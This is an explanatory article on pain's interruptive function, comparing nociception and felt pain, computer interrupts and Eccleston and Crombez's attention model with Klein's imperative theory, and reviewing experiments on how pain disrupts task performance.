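# Pain's interruptive function and imperative theories of pain

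## What it means for pain to interrupt, to command and to be felt

Pain is an unpleasant experience that people usually have when something injures the body or threatens to. A person in pain tends to stop what they are doing, attend to the part that hurts and protect it, and finds it hard to resume. Psychologists have described this effect as an interruption of attention and behaviour, and some philosophers hold that a pain is a kind of command. Both theories raise the question of whether pain has to feel like anything to have this effect.

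This section uses a sprained ankle as its example. A woman is walking downhill to catch a train. Her foot turns on a loose stone, a ligament tears, and within a second she has stopped, lifted the foot and forgotten the train. She sits down on a wall. When she tries to stand, the ankle hurts and she sits again. Some minutes later she remembers the time and starts to work out whether she can limp to the station.

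### Nociception and felt pain

Nerve endings in the woman's ankle responded to the overstretched tissue and sent signals through the spinal cord to the brain. The ankle also hurt. These two events are easy to confuse, and specialists use separate words for them.

Nociception is the nervous system's detection and signalling of stimuli that damage normal tissue or threaten to. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines it as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli". It may raise blood pressure or make a limb withdraw without producing a sensation of pain, as UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* points out. Felt pain is the experience of pain. Philosophers use the term phenomenal character for what an experience is like for the person having it. The phenomenal character of the woman's pain includes its sharpness, its apparent location in the ankle and its unpleasantness,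 which is the aspect that makes it hurt or bother her.

Nociception often occurs without felt pain. The physiologist Charles Sherrington introduced the concept partly to explain the behaviour of dogs whose spinal cords he had separated from their brains. According to *Alcohol use and the pain system*, the dogs still withdrew defensively when something noxious touched them. *Neuroanatomy of spinal nociception and pain in dogs and cats* gives the example of a surgical patient under general anaesthesia. Nociception without pain also occurs throughout the day in healthy people. *Pain Perception and Modulation* reports that nociception prompts small, protective changes of posture that people make without noticing.

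Whether felt pain can occur without nociception is less settled. *Pain Perception and Modulation* counts phantom limb pain, which people feel in a limb they have lost, as an example. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner (2026) disagree in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, holding that nociception is necessary for pain but not sufficient. They would also widen the term "nociception" to cover the immune system's part in the process as well as the nerves'. Both sides accept that damage signals can occur without any feeling, and only this point bears on whether such signals have to be felt.

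The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as an experience. Its current wording, given in *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020), is "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with ...". This replaced a 1979 version that ended "or described in terms of such damage", which seemed to imply that only those who can speak can be in pain. A note to the new version warns against inferring pain solely from activity in sensory neurons.

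This definition covers the pain in the woman's ankle but leaves out that she stopped walking. In *Pain Demands Attention*, the psychologists Eccleston and Crombez (1999) similarly criticized the older wording for not stressing that pain "interrupts attention and behavior and urges one to act". They granted that other things interrupt too, which is a fair reason to leave interruption out of a definition meant to distinguish pain from everything else. But they thought the search for what is unique to pain had led researchers to neglect what it does.

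The 2020 revision nearly included some of this. A draft that the task force published in 2019 used "aversive" instead of "unpleasant". Raja and colleagues explain that "unpleasant" refers to the bad feeling, while "aversive" refers to a bad feeling that results in a change of motivation. The association asked for comments and received 808 responses from 46 countries, with 41.7% satisfied and 41.5% dissatisfied. Critics found "aversive" hard to understand and translate, and one suggestion was that people such as athletes do not always avoid a pain they find unpleasant. The task force judged that both words applied and went back to the simpler one. It also had a 2011 proposal by Andrew Wright, which defined pain as an unpleasant sensation that evolved to motivate behaviour that limits tissue damage or helps recovery. So the current definition leaves out action largely for the sake of plain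 language, and the omission is poor evidence that motivation is marginal to pain.

### How a computer handles an interrupt

Computer engineers have fully worked out one form of interruption, and their vocabulary is useful for thinking about pain. Suppose someone presses a key while a computer is adding up a long column of figures. The keyboard sends the processor an interrupt, a signal to suspend its current activity and deal with something else. *Interrupts* (2005), Gary Burt's lecture notes for students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describes the steps that follow. The processor finishes its current instruction, checks for waiting interrupts and picks one. It saves its place in the program, then uses the interrupt's number to find the handler, a piece of code for that kind of event, which reads the key. The handler then restores what the processor saved, and the addition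 continues from the next instruction as if nothing had happened.

The woman's return to her walk is much rougher than a processor's return to its program. She has to remember where she was going, and the sprained ankle has changed what she can do to get there. Her sprain more closely resembles an interrupt signal that persists. Some devices send a brief pulse, but others keep their interrupt line active until something removes the cause, so a processor that returns to its program without fixing the fault will soon have to break off again.

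When several signals arrive together, the processor needs an order in which to handle them. Priority is a demand's place in the order in which a person or machine meets demands, given everything else going on. The chip maker Microchip's *Exception Types* gives each kind of event a priority number, with lower numbers for more urgent events. A reset, which stops the processor and starts it afresh, has priority −3. Two other events have fixed priorities of −2 and −1. Software can set the priorities of most of the others, from memory errors to ordinary signals from devices, and can also disable them.

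Disabling interrupts matters because a machine that anything could interrupt at any time might never complete a delicate job. Masking an interrupt makes the processor ignore or temporarily delay it. The usual reason for doing this, given in Brooklyn College's *Interrupts*, is that some critical operating system code must run without a break, so the processor turns off the maskable request lines until that code has finished. But a machine that could mask everything might fail to respond to an emergency, so designers add a non-maskable interrupt, which the running program cannot disable. Burt gives power failure and machine errors as causes. In Microchip's scheme, this interrupt has priority −2, is permanently enabled, and can be preempted only by a reset.

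The term "non-maskable" slightly overstates how hard an interrupt is to stop. On the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s games console, the picture chip sent the processor a non-maskable interrupt every time the screen refreshed. A program could not block that signal at the processor, but it could stop the picture chip from sending it by changing one bit in that chip. Similarly, the woman with the sprain cannot get rid of her pain by deciding not to have it, but an injection of local anaesthetic near the right nerve would stop it.

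A computer can handle an interrupt without feeling anything. It compares numbers, stores one address and loads another. The most urgent signal differs from the least urgent only in its priority and in whether software can turn it off.

### Three ways of overriding a pain

People speak loosely of overriding, ignoring or pushing through pain. They may mean that someone acted against the pain, turned attention away from it or switched off the signal.

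The woman acts against her pain if she gets up and limps to the station. The ankle hurts at every step and she still feels pressed to stop, but catching the train matters more to her. An exchange on a blog post by the philosopher Colin Klein, *Imperativism: But what about…?* (2015), illustrates how strong that pressure can remain. A reader named Assaf imagined someone running from a wolf on a hurt ankle, who is quite sure that this is no time to protect the ankle but limps anyway. Klein conceded that some practised meditators and some people with long-term pain may be able to reason themselves out of the pressure, but he was unsure what to make of such reports.

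She might instead stay on the wall and telephone a friend, and for a few minutes hardly notice the ankle. She has done nothing contrary to the pain, since her foot is still off the ground. Her nerves go on signalling, so nociception certainly continues during the call, and the hurt comes back when the call ends or she moves the foot. But it would be odd to say that the pain continued at full strength while she was unaware of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* notes, the ordinary concept of pain allows no difference between seeming to be in pain and being in pain, and talk of unfelt pains has "an air of paradox".

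The local anaesthetic blocks the nerve signal, so she could walk without a limp and tear the ligament further. Klein's *Pain vs Suffering* (2015) describes a similar case, in which he takes morphine for an aching ankle so that he can keep exercising. The drug, he writes, "will eliminate the pain but not the problem". But morphine does not always eliminate pain. In the post that drew Assaf's comment, Klein recalls being given morphine for a badly fractured ankle at the age of 13 and finding that he still felt the pain but no longer cared about it. A patient who reports that a painkiller worked may therefore mean that the pain has gone, or only that it has stopped mattering.

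Of the three, only switching the signal off resembles masking. Acting against a pain is more like a processor taking an interrupt, running the handler and returning to its program with the fault unrepaired. A person who walks a mile on a sprained ankle shows that another goal can outrank the pain, but she may have no power at all to turn the pain off.

### Whether a damage signal has to be felt

Suppose a creature's damage signals must meet two conditions. They must take priority over most of its other demands most of the time, because an injury is liable to get worse if the creature delays attending to it. The creature must also be unable to switch them off at will, because otherwise it would do so whenever an injury was inconvenient. Does a creature whose signals meet both conditions have to feel them?

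The question is whether a signal has to be felt. Asking this about pain itself would be pointless if, as the ordinary concept implies, there is no unfelt pain. Protective behaviour alone cannot settle the question, because an onlooker would see the same movement whether or not the person felt pain. Nociception makes people shift in their seats without their knowing it, while Klein, replying to a reader of *Pain vs Suffering*, describes feeling a bit of pain in the buttock and moving in his chair because of it.

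The processor suggests that an interrupt does not have to be felt in every machine that anyone could build. Its non-maskable interrupt outranks nearly everything else and the running program cannot disable it, yet nothing in how it works requires feeling. But ranking is easy in a processor, because its designers listed a few events and fixed the top of the order in advance. The woman on the wall has to weigh her ankle against a train, the failing light and perhaps a promise to a friend, and nobody ranked these before she set out. In animals, feeling may be what allows such different demands to compete at all. It is equally possible that the ranking would work just as well without feeling, and that felt pain accompanies it for some other reason.

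In Eccleston and Crombez's model, pain interrupts whatever a person is attending to and "imposes a new action priority to escape". The person still feels a pull to finish the interrupted activity. A woman who sits down because of pain on her way to a train, for example, may after a while again feel the need to catch it. How much a pain interrupts depends on features such as its intensity and how threatening it is, and on what else is happening.

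The other account holds that a pain is, or at least includes, a command to protect part of the body. In *Imperativism: The Big Picture* (2015), Klein expresses the ache in his left ankle as "Don't put weight on me!" Someone can obey or disobey that command but cannot call it true or false. Klein also gives each such command a priority, meant to capture how intense the pain is. A review of his book *What the Body Commands* contrasts his account with the more familiar view that a person with a sprained ankle has an experience that represents the ankle as damaged, and that this representation may be true or false. In *The Imperative View of Pain*, David Bain rejects the command account, arguing among other things that a command cannot explain pain's unpleasantness.

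Eccleston and Crombez start from pain as an experience and describe what it does to attention and action, so the new priority is an effect of the pain. Klein instead makes the priority part of the pain's content, which he intends to explain what the pain is like. If he is right, someone who feels an intense pain in the ankle thereby has a high-ranking demand, but it would not follow that every high-ranking demand is felt.

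## How psychologists model pain as an interruption

### Why an agent with many goals needs interrupts

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, made the case for interruption three decades before psychologists applied it to pain. He was answering the complaint that computer simulations of thinking pursued a single goal, whereas people act from several motives at once. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, assumed that the human nervous system does only a few things at a time. In a tenth of a second, it can work on perhaps seven familiar items. Such a system can still serve many goals by queuing them. For example, someone who gets hungry while writing a letter can finish the letter and then eat.

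Queuing works only if the goals together take up a small part of the time available and each arises well before it becomes a matter of survival. Hunger usually meets the second condition, because the body stores food and people feel hungry long before they starve. The goal of dodging a stone flying towards the letter-writer's head doesn't meet it, because that goal arises only moments before the stone hits. A queue can't reliably handle such urgent goals because it doesn't take deadlines into account.

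Simon concluded that the system needs interrupts. Part of it must monitor almost continuously for conditions that call for a break, either alongside the main activity or in rapid alternation with it. That part must also be able to set the current activity aside when an urgent need arises, after which the person may resume or abandon the activity. Simon named three sources of urgent need: sudden events that warn of danger, bodily needs such as thirst, and memories that arouse anxiety. Pain is not on his list, though a sprained ankle partly fits the first two, since it starts with a sudden event and then keeps signaling the state of the body. Simon identified the interrupt mechanism with emotion. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later developed a related theory, in which emotions accompany interruptions among a person's goals.

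Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, described how one action might displace another. They called a stored routine for an action, such as braking a car, a schema. Each active schema has an activation value, and it takes control when that value passes a threshold. Incompatible schemas lower one another's values. A supervisory attentional mechanism can also raise or lower the values, but it cannot select a schema itself. People need this mechanism for planning, correcting errors, handling new or dangerous tasks, and resisting habit or temptation. Because it can only adjust the values, a strong enough stimulus can override a person's deliberate effort to concentrate, as when people hear their own name or a word that an experimenter has paired with electric shocks.

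In this scheme, pain could trigger a routine directly, as when the woman with the sprain lifts her foot. It could also activate the supervisory mechanism, as when she works out whether she can limp to the station. Eccleston and Crombez drew mainly on the second possibility. They adopted an idea from a later version of the theory, that a new, higher goal of self-protection must always be able to interrupt, and they thought pain was an ideal candidate for imposing that goal.

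People also need some protection from interruption, as a processor does when it masks signals. The psychologist Alan Allport, whom Eccleston and Crombez quote, wrote in 1989 that attention has to reconcile "the need for continuity of attentional engagement, against the need for its interruptibility". Van Ryckeghem and Crombez, in *Pain and Attention*, illustrate this with a professor giving a lecture while students laugh and shout outside. He has to ignore them to finish. But if they start shouting for help, he has to stop and look out the window, because the building may be on fire. He can do both only if he keeps processing the noise to some extent while ignoring it.

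### The burnt tongue

Eccleston and Crombez built their 1999 model on Allport's definition of attention as the selection of information for action. Earlier psychologists had compared attention to a filter, or to a limited supply that several tasks share. On the supply view, people in pain perform tasks badly because the pain leaves them too little attention. Under Allport's definition, a person who attends to a pain has already begun to do something about it, so Eccleston and Crombez treat the urge to escape as intrinsic to the selection of pain. Van Ryckeghem and Crombez think the evidence counts against the supply view, since harder tasks do not reliably dull pain more than easy ones.

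The model has seven components: the environment, the many demands that arise from it, the senses, the action programs that produce behaviour, the focal task that holds attention, threat, and moderators that strengthen or weaken the interruption. Eccleston and Crombez show how these fit together by asking the reader to imagine a party where a friend is telling an interesting story.

The environment at the party makes many demands. Some never reach the guest's senses, such as the smell of food behind a closed kitchen door. Others reach the senses without taking up attention, such as the pull of gravity on the muscles. Listening to the story is the focal task, and the action programs for listening have priority. The guest also breathes, stays upright, shifts weight and eats without attending to any of it. Nothing harmful is present, so the threat component is dormant.

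Then the guest bites into something hot. The senses register a noxious stimulus, the threat component becomes active, and the guest's attention shifts from the story to the burnt tongue. The programs for listening halt and programs for escape take priority. Even activities that needed no attention change, such as breathing, which goes from regular breaths to a sharp intake. But the friend is still talking, so the guest's attention switches between two strong demands until the pain fades, and then returns to the story.

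Eccleston and Crombez drew the two situations as diagrams, with thicker arrows for stronger influences. They gave no equations, put no numbers on the arrows, and described their guiding principles as "nascent". Psychologists can therefore use the model to suggest what makes an interruption more likely, but not to calculate how bad a burn has to be to draw someone's attention away from a good story.

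### Threat, moderators and the pull of the unfinished task

Eccleston and Crombez give threat its own component in their model because they think pain interrupts through threat. They cite an experiment in which merely warning participants that strong shocks might come made mild ones more disruptive. But they also list threat as a moderator, alongside intensity and novelty, so it is both the means by which pain interrupts and a factor that affects how much it interrupts. They conceded that nobody knew how the moderators related to one another or to threat. Van Ryckeghem and Crombez report an unresolved dispute over whether threat belongs to the stimulus or comes from the person's expectations.

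Some moderators are features of the pain itself, including its intensity, novelty and predictability. Pain interrupts more when it is new or unexpected. Simon had expected most interruptions to become rarer with practice. A novice cyclist, for example, keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, but can ride and talk once skilled. Pain seems to follow this pattern only partly. Eccleston and Crombez cite experiments in which repeated painful shocks disturbed a task less and less but never stopped disturbing it.

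The person and the situation also affect how strongly pain interrupts. Catastrophic thinking means expecting the worst outcome or misreading events as disastrous. A guest who thinks this way, and takes the burn for a serious injury, will find it harder to get back to the story. People who notice their bodily sensations a great deal also seem to be interrupted more, though only when the pain is intense. Emotional arousal can reduce the interruption, since strong pleasure or extreme excitement may take priority over pain.

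These are only tendencies. *Impact of Experimentally Induced Pain on Logical Reasoning* describes the findings on pain and attention as only partly consistent. Vlaeyen, Morley and Crombez (2016), in *The experimental analysis of the interruptive, interfering, and identity-distorting effects*, point out that some participants show no interruption.

Unlike the address that a processor stores, the interrupted story still competes for attention, since the guest wants to hear how it ends even while their tongue burns. Eccleston and Crombez think the best response to two such demands is to switch rapidly between them, and they describe coping with pain as returning quickly to the interrupted task. So someone may be interrupted a dozen times in a minute and still follow most of the story.

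### Chronic pain as chronic interruption

Switching works at the party because the tongue soon stops hurting. Van Ryckeghem and Crombez imagine a man whose back has ached for years, although doctors can find no damage. As he walks through a park to meet a friend, the ache keeps drawing his attention, and he may eventually cancel the meeting and go home.

A person with chronic pain attends to the pain, which prompts him to escape, but he has nothing to escape from. Eccleston and Crombez argue that he keeps attending to it, even though this never leads to anything useful, and that this is the normal process at work in a situation where it cannot succeed. They propose redefining chronic pain as chronic interruption, which removes the need to assume that such patients have disordered attention. *The impact of pain on memory*, a study of people with back pain or migraine, still starts from this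 description, in which the interruption continues after the source of danger has gone and may contribute to the memory problems that patients report.

Simon thought that most interruptions lead to useful responses, but that an intense, persistent stimulus may keep interrupting the response it prompted, so that no organised behaviour gets under way. Eccleston and Crombez describe something similar in patients who keep trying to remove the source of a pain that nobody can remove. These patients come to see every difficulty as a pain problem, and repeated failure does not lead them to try anything new. Eccleston and Crombez suggest that it may help to accept the pain as insoluble and work on the disability and distress instead, though they saw no agreement on how patients reach such acceptance.

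Interruption is only one effect of chronic pain. Vlaeyen and colleagues distinguish it from the interference that comes when people learn to avoid whatever might hurt. A man who has stopped going to the park to avoid back pain misses his walks even on days when his back doesn't hurt. The longer this lasts, the further his life departs from the one he values, and Vlaeyen and colleagues think this gap damages his sense of who he is.

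### How current goals change the interruption

In *Keeping pain in mind*, Van Damme, Crombez and colleagues (2010) revised the model to centre on the person's goals. They borrowed from motivation research the idea of goal shielding, in which commitment to one goal makes rival goals and distracting information less accessible. In one study they cite, people who were determined to stay faithful to a partner paid little attention to pictures of attractive strangers.

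In this motivational account, a pain can gain attention through its own features or through the person's goals. Van Damme and colleagues imagine a man who feels a shooting pain while working at his office. The pain has nothing to do with his work, but it may interrupt him simply because it is intense or new. It will interrupt him less if he is absorbed in a report with a close deadline. But if he had hernia surgery the year before and takes the pain as a sign of a new injury, dealing with his back becomes his main goal. His work then suffers because he is monitoring his back for pain and other signs of damage.

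The 1999 model allowed for competing demands, but it explained the capture of attention mainly by features of the pain. On the later account, the same pain may interrupt the same person a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what they are trying to do. Van Damme and colleagues still regard pain as an evolved alarm, and they do not think that pursuing a goal can completely shield attention from it. But they question how much of the interruption in laboratory studies is automatic. Participants who know that shocks are coming may be watching for them, and that goal would then produce part of the effect.

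The revision also gives a second reason why chronic pain keeps interrupting. People normally drop a goal once they have reached it. A patient whose goal is to be completely free of pain may never reach it, so the goal stays active and continues to direct attention to the pain. If this is right, patients who give up the goal should suffer less interference. In *Approach–Avoidance Motivation and Goal Adaptation in Chronic Pain*, patients who focused more on eliminating pain reported more interference in daily life, and those who were readier to let go of goals reported less. But patients who more fully accepted that their pain was insoluble reported more interference, which the researchers had not predicted. These associations don't show which came first, and severe interference may convince people that their pain has no solution.

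So far, few studies have tested the account directly. In a conference *Book of Abstracts*, the pain researcher Moayedi describes experiments in which harmless stimuli affected every task, while the effect of pain varied with how much the task was worth. In *Attention and pain*, Crombez (2017) draws a more radical conclusion from the motivational view and proposes redefining pain as "an urge to escape from bodily threat". The urge would then be the pain itself, rather than an effect of it as in 1999, which brings Crombez close to the philosophers who hold that a pain is a command.

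### What in the model needs feeling

Most of the components, like a processor's interrupt, could work without feeling. For example, a record of the unfinished task could be enough to prompt a return to it. Norman and Shallice also offer a common scale for unlike demands, such as those of a burn and a story, because they let priorities pass between schemas through "the single variable of amount of activation". The two demands can then be compared as numbers. Feeling is therefore not the only conceivable way to compare such demands, although Norman and Shallice do not explain what determines the right number for a burn.

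None of these authors set out to explain feeling. Norman and Shallice decline to discuss how consciousness corresponds to their mechanisms. Simon assumes that a sudden stimulus interrupts the current goals and arouses the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate, and that the person then feels the arousal. If so, the feeling cannot have caused the interruption. But Simon was writing about the feelings that go with emotions such as fear, and the hurt of a burn might well come sooner.

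Eccleston and Crombez are harder to classify because they sometimes write that attention selects pain and sometimes that it selects "the noxious input". If attention selects pain, the person already feels it, but if attention selects the nociceptive signal, that signal may gain priority before anything hurts. Crombez's later work fits the second reading better. Crombez describes attention as a key process in turning nociception into the experience of pain, and Van Damme and colleagues treat pain as a perception that results from nociception. Felt pain might then result from the signal gaining priority over other demands on attention, though it could still help to keep the person trying to escape.

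Threat is the component most likely to require feeling. A volunteer warned about strong shocks has little reason to expect an injury. She presumably dreads how the shocks will feel, and this dread gives even mild ones a higher priority. If so, the remembered or imagined unpleasantness of pain helps set its priority. Someone who thinks priority is enough could reply that a system might learn to treat strong damage signals as bad, and raise the priority of anything that predicts them, without feeling anything. Eccleston and Crombez's model is compatible with both views because it doesn't specify how the brain judges how threatening a stimulus is.

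## What experiments show about pain and attention

### Measuring an interruption

Eccleston and Crombez drew their model from experiments that measure how much a pain worsens performance on a task. They call this design a primary-task paradigm. Researchers had more often studied whether a task dulls pain, for example by asking volunteers with a hand in cold water to add numbers or imagine planning a party. In 1971, Walker gave students painful electric shocks while they did a demanding movement task. The task did not help the students tolerate more pain, but the pain made them worse at the task. Eccleston and Crombez describe this discovery as lucky.

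*The role of attention bias malleability* describes a simple 2024 experiment. Participants hear 201 tones at irregular intervals over four minutes and press a button after each one. They do this with and without painful heat. The researchers treat any increase in reaction times and errors during the heat as interference by pain.

Such experiments test only part of the model, because the volunteers have agreed to keep working instead of trying to escape. They can also usually stop the pain if it becomes unbearable, which makes it less threatening, as *Impact of Experimentally Induced Pain on Logical Reasoning* points out. The experiments therefore measure how much pain still interrupts people who know it is harmless and are trying to ignore it. Laboratory pain often delays a response by a few hundredths of a second, a much smaller interruption than a sprained ankle that stops a walk altogether.

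### The start of a pain and the threat of a worse one

Crombez and his colleagues ran a series of these experiments in the 1990s. In the first, which Eccleston and Crombez describe, students listened to noises and judged whether each was long (200 milliseconds) or short (100 milliseconds). The experimenters told them to ignore anything they saw or felt. During the task, the students felt five seconds of painful heat at 46°C, a stimulus none of them had felt before. They performed considerably worse during the pain, and the effect was larger at the beginning of the pain than at the end.

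Crombez, Eccleston and colleagues measured the timing more closely in *The disruptive nature of pain* (1996). Their volunteers judged whether tones were high or low while receiving painful electrical stimulation or, as a control, looking at a picture of a woman's face. Some tones came 100 milliseconds after the pain or picture began, some 1,500 milliseconds after it began, and others a second after it ended. Pain disrupted performance most at 100 milliseconds. At 1,500 milliseconds, volunteers in pain did no worse than those looking at the picture. So it seems people can be in pain, at least briefly, without the pain measurably disrupting a simple task. In this experiment, pain acted more like a device that sends one brief pulse than one that keeps its interrupt line active.

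Novelty probably explains some of pain's interference with attention at onset, since knowing when a shock will come reduces the interference. Repetition also reduces it but never eliminates it.

The same team ran the experiment in which a warning of strong shocks made mild ones more disruptive. They warned only half of the students, and those students did worse than the others at the tone task just after each mild shock began. In a further experiment, they told all the students to expect intense pain but gave them only mild shocks. The threat disrupted performance more in students who tended to think catastrophically about pain. In both experiments, people's expectations made the mild shocks more disruptive, which is strong evidence that the physical strength of a stimulus does not by itself determine its priority. Eccleston and Crombez's review reports the direction of these effects but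 not their size.

Signs of coming pain can also attract attention by themselves. *Attentional bias to pain-related information*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found that healthy volunteers attended more to signals of impending pain than to other signals. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.68. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In a 2025 virtual-reality experiment, *The association between pain-related cognitive biases and their impact upon task interference*, healthy participants judged whether each item in a series matched the one two steps earlier (a 2-back task). They worked more slowly when they saw a cue for pain or an ambiguous cue that had never been followed by pain.

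### Brief and lasting pain

If pain disrupts a task mainly when it begins, a long pain should disrupt it little more than a short one. Sinke, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) compared the two in 34 healthy adults in *Phasic and Tonic Pain Differentially Impact the Interruptive Function of Pain*. Letters appeared at about ten a second, and participants pressed a button at every "A" and then reported how many they had seen. Painful heat on the forearm lasted 2 seconds in one session and 18 seconds in the other, with a lower temperature for the longer pain so that both felt equally intense.

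Pain made participants slightly worse at both parts of the task. In the session with brief pain, they detected 83.3% of the targets when in pain and 85.8% when not. In the session with long pain, they detected 80.3% and 82.2%. Longer pain did not significantly increase the loss. If pain interfered only at its onset, the loss should have been much smaller when averaged over 18 seconds, so this result suggests that pain can keep interfering after it begins. The letter task was harder than judging a tone, which may be why the later interference showed.

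Participants did worse throughout the session with long pain, even on pain-free trials. Sinke and colleagues suggest that expectation was responsible, since participants had predicted that longer pain would harm their performance more. But the pain-free trials in that session also ran in blocks of 18 seconds, so participants may have done worse because they were tired.

### Which tasks suffer

Intense chronic pain can disrupt a hard task while leaving an easier one unaffected. In a 1994 study described by Eccleston and Crombez, Eccleston compared people without pain to chronic pain patients, whom he divided into high-intensity and low-intensity groups. He first gave them an easy numerical version of the Stroop task, in which people respond to one feature of what they see and ignore a conflicting one. For example, they might count the digits on a card and ignore which digit is printed. Neither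 patient group did worse than the people without pain. When Eccleston made the task harder by doubling the number of possible responses, the patients with intense pain did markedly worse than both the patients with milder pain and the people with none.

Eccleston found the same result in a second study, and neither medication nor mood explained it. But he could not choose who had intense pain, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how well they slept. Experimenters who cause pain in healthy volunteers can avoid this problem by testing the same people with and without pain.

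Moore, Keogh and Eccleston (2012), in *The interruptive effect of pain on attention*, did this with seven tasks in seven experiments. Healthy adults performed each task with painful heat, with warmth that did not hurt, and with no heat. Pain impaired performance on three of the tasks:

- an n-back task, which is the general form of the 2-back task
- switching between tasks
- dividing attention between tasks

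Pain did not impair the other four tasks, which involved watching for a target over a long period, ignoring distracting items beside a target, using a cue to find a target, and holding back a response. Moore, Keogh and Eccleston concluded that pain mainly affects complex tasks, in which people have to process several cues and control where their attention goes.

However, a task's difficulty does not reliably predict whether pain will disrupt it. In a 2017 study, *Cognitive load selectively influences the interruptive effect of pain on attention*, the same three researchers made participants hold more in memory while doing tasks that had proved sensitive to pain. According to a summary in *Challenging Cognitive Load Theory*, pain interfered only with a test of attention span, and only when the memory load was high. The researchers were surprised that it did not affect switching or divided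 attention even then.

Everyday activities are more complicated than any of these tasks, so pain might disrupt them more. Keogh, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *The Disruptive Effects of Pain on Complex Cognitive Performance and Executive Control*, asked 62 adults to cook a simulated breakfast on a computer. Participants had to time five foods, which took between 2 and 5.5 minutes to cook, so that all would be ready together. Between checks on the food, they laid places at a table on another screen. Half of the participants did this with heat on the ankle that fluctuated around their pain threshold, the temperature at which heat starts to hurt.

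Participants in pain cooked as well as the others but did worse at laying the table. The experimenters had told everyone that cooking was the main goal. People in mild pain seem to have kept up the more important task and let the other slip, as a system that ranks its demands would. An experiment that measured only the cooking would have found no effect of pain. In a second test, participants spent ten minutes making words from two sets of letters. Pain changed how they thought they had divided their time between the sets, but not how many words they found.

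People can also do hard reasoning while in pain. In October 2024, *Impact of Experimentally Induced Pain on Logical Reasoning* reported an experiment in which 98 women solved visual puzzles by working out the rule behind a pattern. During the second half of the puzzles, 51 of them had painful heat applied to their forearms, and they rated the pain at almost 5 out of 10 on average. They scored as well and answered as quickly as the women without pain. Electrical activity in the brain differed between the groups, and the researchers think the women in pain had less attention available for the puzzles but still enough to solve them. By contrast, *Association of Pain During the Evaluation of Delirium* (Álvarez and Parada, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment in which volunteers in moderate pain remembered short series of digits less accurately.

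### Switching tasks and returning to them

People usually respond more slowly when they switch tasks than when they repeat one, a difference psychologists call a switch cost. One might expect pain to increase it, since someone who has just stopped one task and not yet started the next has nothing to hold their attention.

Attridge, Keogh and Eccleston (2016), in *The effect of pain on task switching*, ran three studies to test whether pain makes it harder to switch between tasks. In the first, 44 people alternated between judging whether a number was odd or even and whether it was higher or lower than 5. Painful heat on the ankle had no significant effect on their speed, accuracy or switch costs (how much worse people perform when they switch tasks than when they repeat one). Attridge and colleagues thought that laboratory pain might not be threatening enough and that the sample might be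 too small, so they recruited 1,078 people online, many of whom already had headaches, bad backs or other pains. Those in pain took 968 milliseconds to respond on average, compared with 908 for those without pain, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. But people in pain were slower whether they switched or repeated tasks, and their switch costs were no larger. The pattern was the same in a third study, with 3,208 people and more complicated tasks.

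The online samples are by far the largest in this field, and they make it likely that people in ordinary pain are a little slower. They are weaker evidence that the pain itself slows them, because people who are in pain on a given day differ in other ways from people who are not. Attridge and colleagues adjusted for factors such as age and background noise in the second study, but they could not adjust for everything.

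In *The interruptive effect of pain in a multi-task environment*, Van Ryckeghem, Crombez and colleagues (2012) found that pain affected switching between tasks. Sixty students named the shape, colour or orientation of a figure, depending on a cue. One of the three tasks sometimes came with an electric shock to the wrist. The shock was slightly painful for half of the students and the strongest they were willing to bear for the other half.

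During a shock, the students answered in 707 milliseconds on average, compared with 669 on a task unrelated to pain (d = 0.20), a difference just short of statistical significance. The effect on the next task was larger. After a shock, the students took 751 milliseconds to respond, compared with 669 after a neutral task (d = 0.43), and the delay was greater if they had to switch tasks. Strong shocks slowed the next response by 125 milliseconds and weak ones by 38. Each shock lasted 300 milliseconds and ended well before the next task began, so pain can disturb what people do after it has stopped. Expecting a shock did not slow the students on the current task, unlike the cues in the virtual-reality experiment.

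The results of these experiments may differ because the pain came at different times. Attridge and colleagues' participants either felt pain on and off throughout a block of trials or were already in pain when they arrived. Van Ryckeghem and colleagues' students felt a sudden shock during one task and then had to prepare for another. The second design is closer to an interruption, after which a person has to return to work.

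In all these experiments, participants continued their tasks. Outside the laboratory, people often stop because of pain and return to what they were doing minutes or hours later. In *Interrupted by pain*, Gatzounis, Schrooten and colleagues divide such an episode into stages. For example, someone writing a report feels pain in her back. She may finish her sentence before getting up, which gives her a chance to note where she is and that she means to come back. She then walks around until the pain eases or she notices a deadline, returns to her desk, and has to recall what she was going to write.

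People need time to store their place in a task before they leave it. Gatzounis and colleagues suggest that people who fear pain may stop too abruptly to do this, and that the task is then harder to resume. They base much of their model on research into interruptions other than pain, which found, for example, that people recover less well from long interruptions and better from ones they expect. These findings may not apply to pain, which is unpleasant, threatening and often unpredictable.

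Few experiments had tested the model when Gatzounis and colleagues proposed it. In one experiment they cite, volunteers did a mental task with or without interruptions by pain. Those who thought catastrophically about pain tended to spend less time on the task after an interruption than without one, while the others tended to spend more. Interruption by pain may therefore discourage some people and make others more persistent.

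### How large and consistent the effect is

Gong, Fan and Luo (2019), in *Does experimentally induced pain affect attention?*, pooled experiments on healthy volunteers. They found 1,325 records, but only eight studies met their criteria, and they judged all eight to be at high risk of bias. In none of the eight had the researchers calculated in advance how many participants they needed.

Gong and colleagues looked at three kinds of attention. One was alerting, which means staying ready to respond. Pain slowed responses on tests of alerting by 9 milliseconds, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) from 4 to 14. This estimate comes from seven comparisons in only two studies, and six of the seven appear to come from one of them. Gong and colleagues entered that study's fastest, middle and slowest responses separately for mild and for moderate pain. Entering the same people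 several times makes an estimate seem more precise than it is.

In tests of orienting, which means directing attention to a place, pain or a cue that predicted it sped up responses to a target in the same place by about 7 milliseconds and slowed responses to a target elsewhere by about 7 milliseconds. Neither effect quite reached statistical significance.

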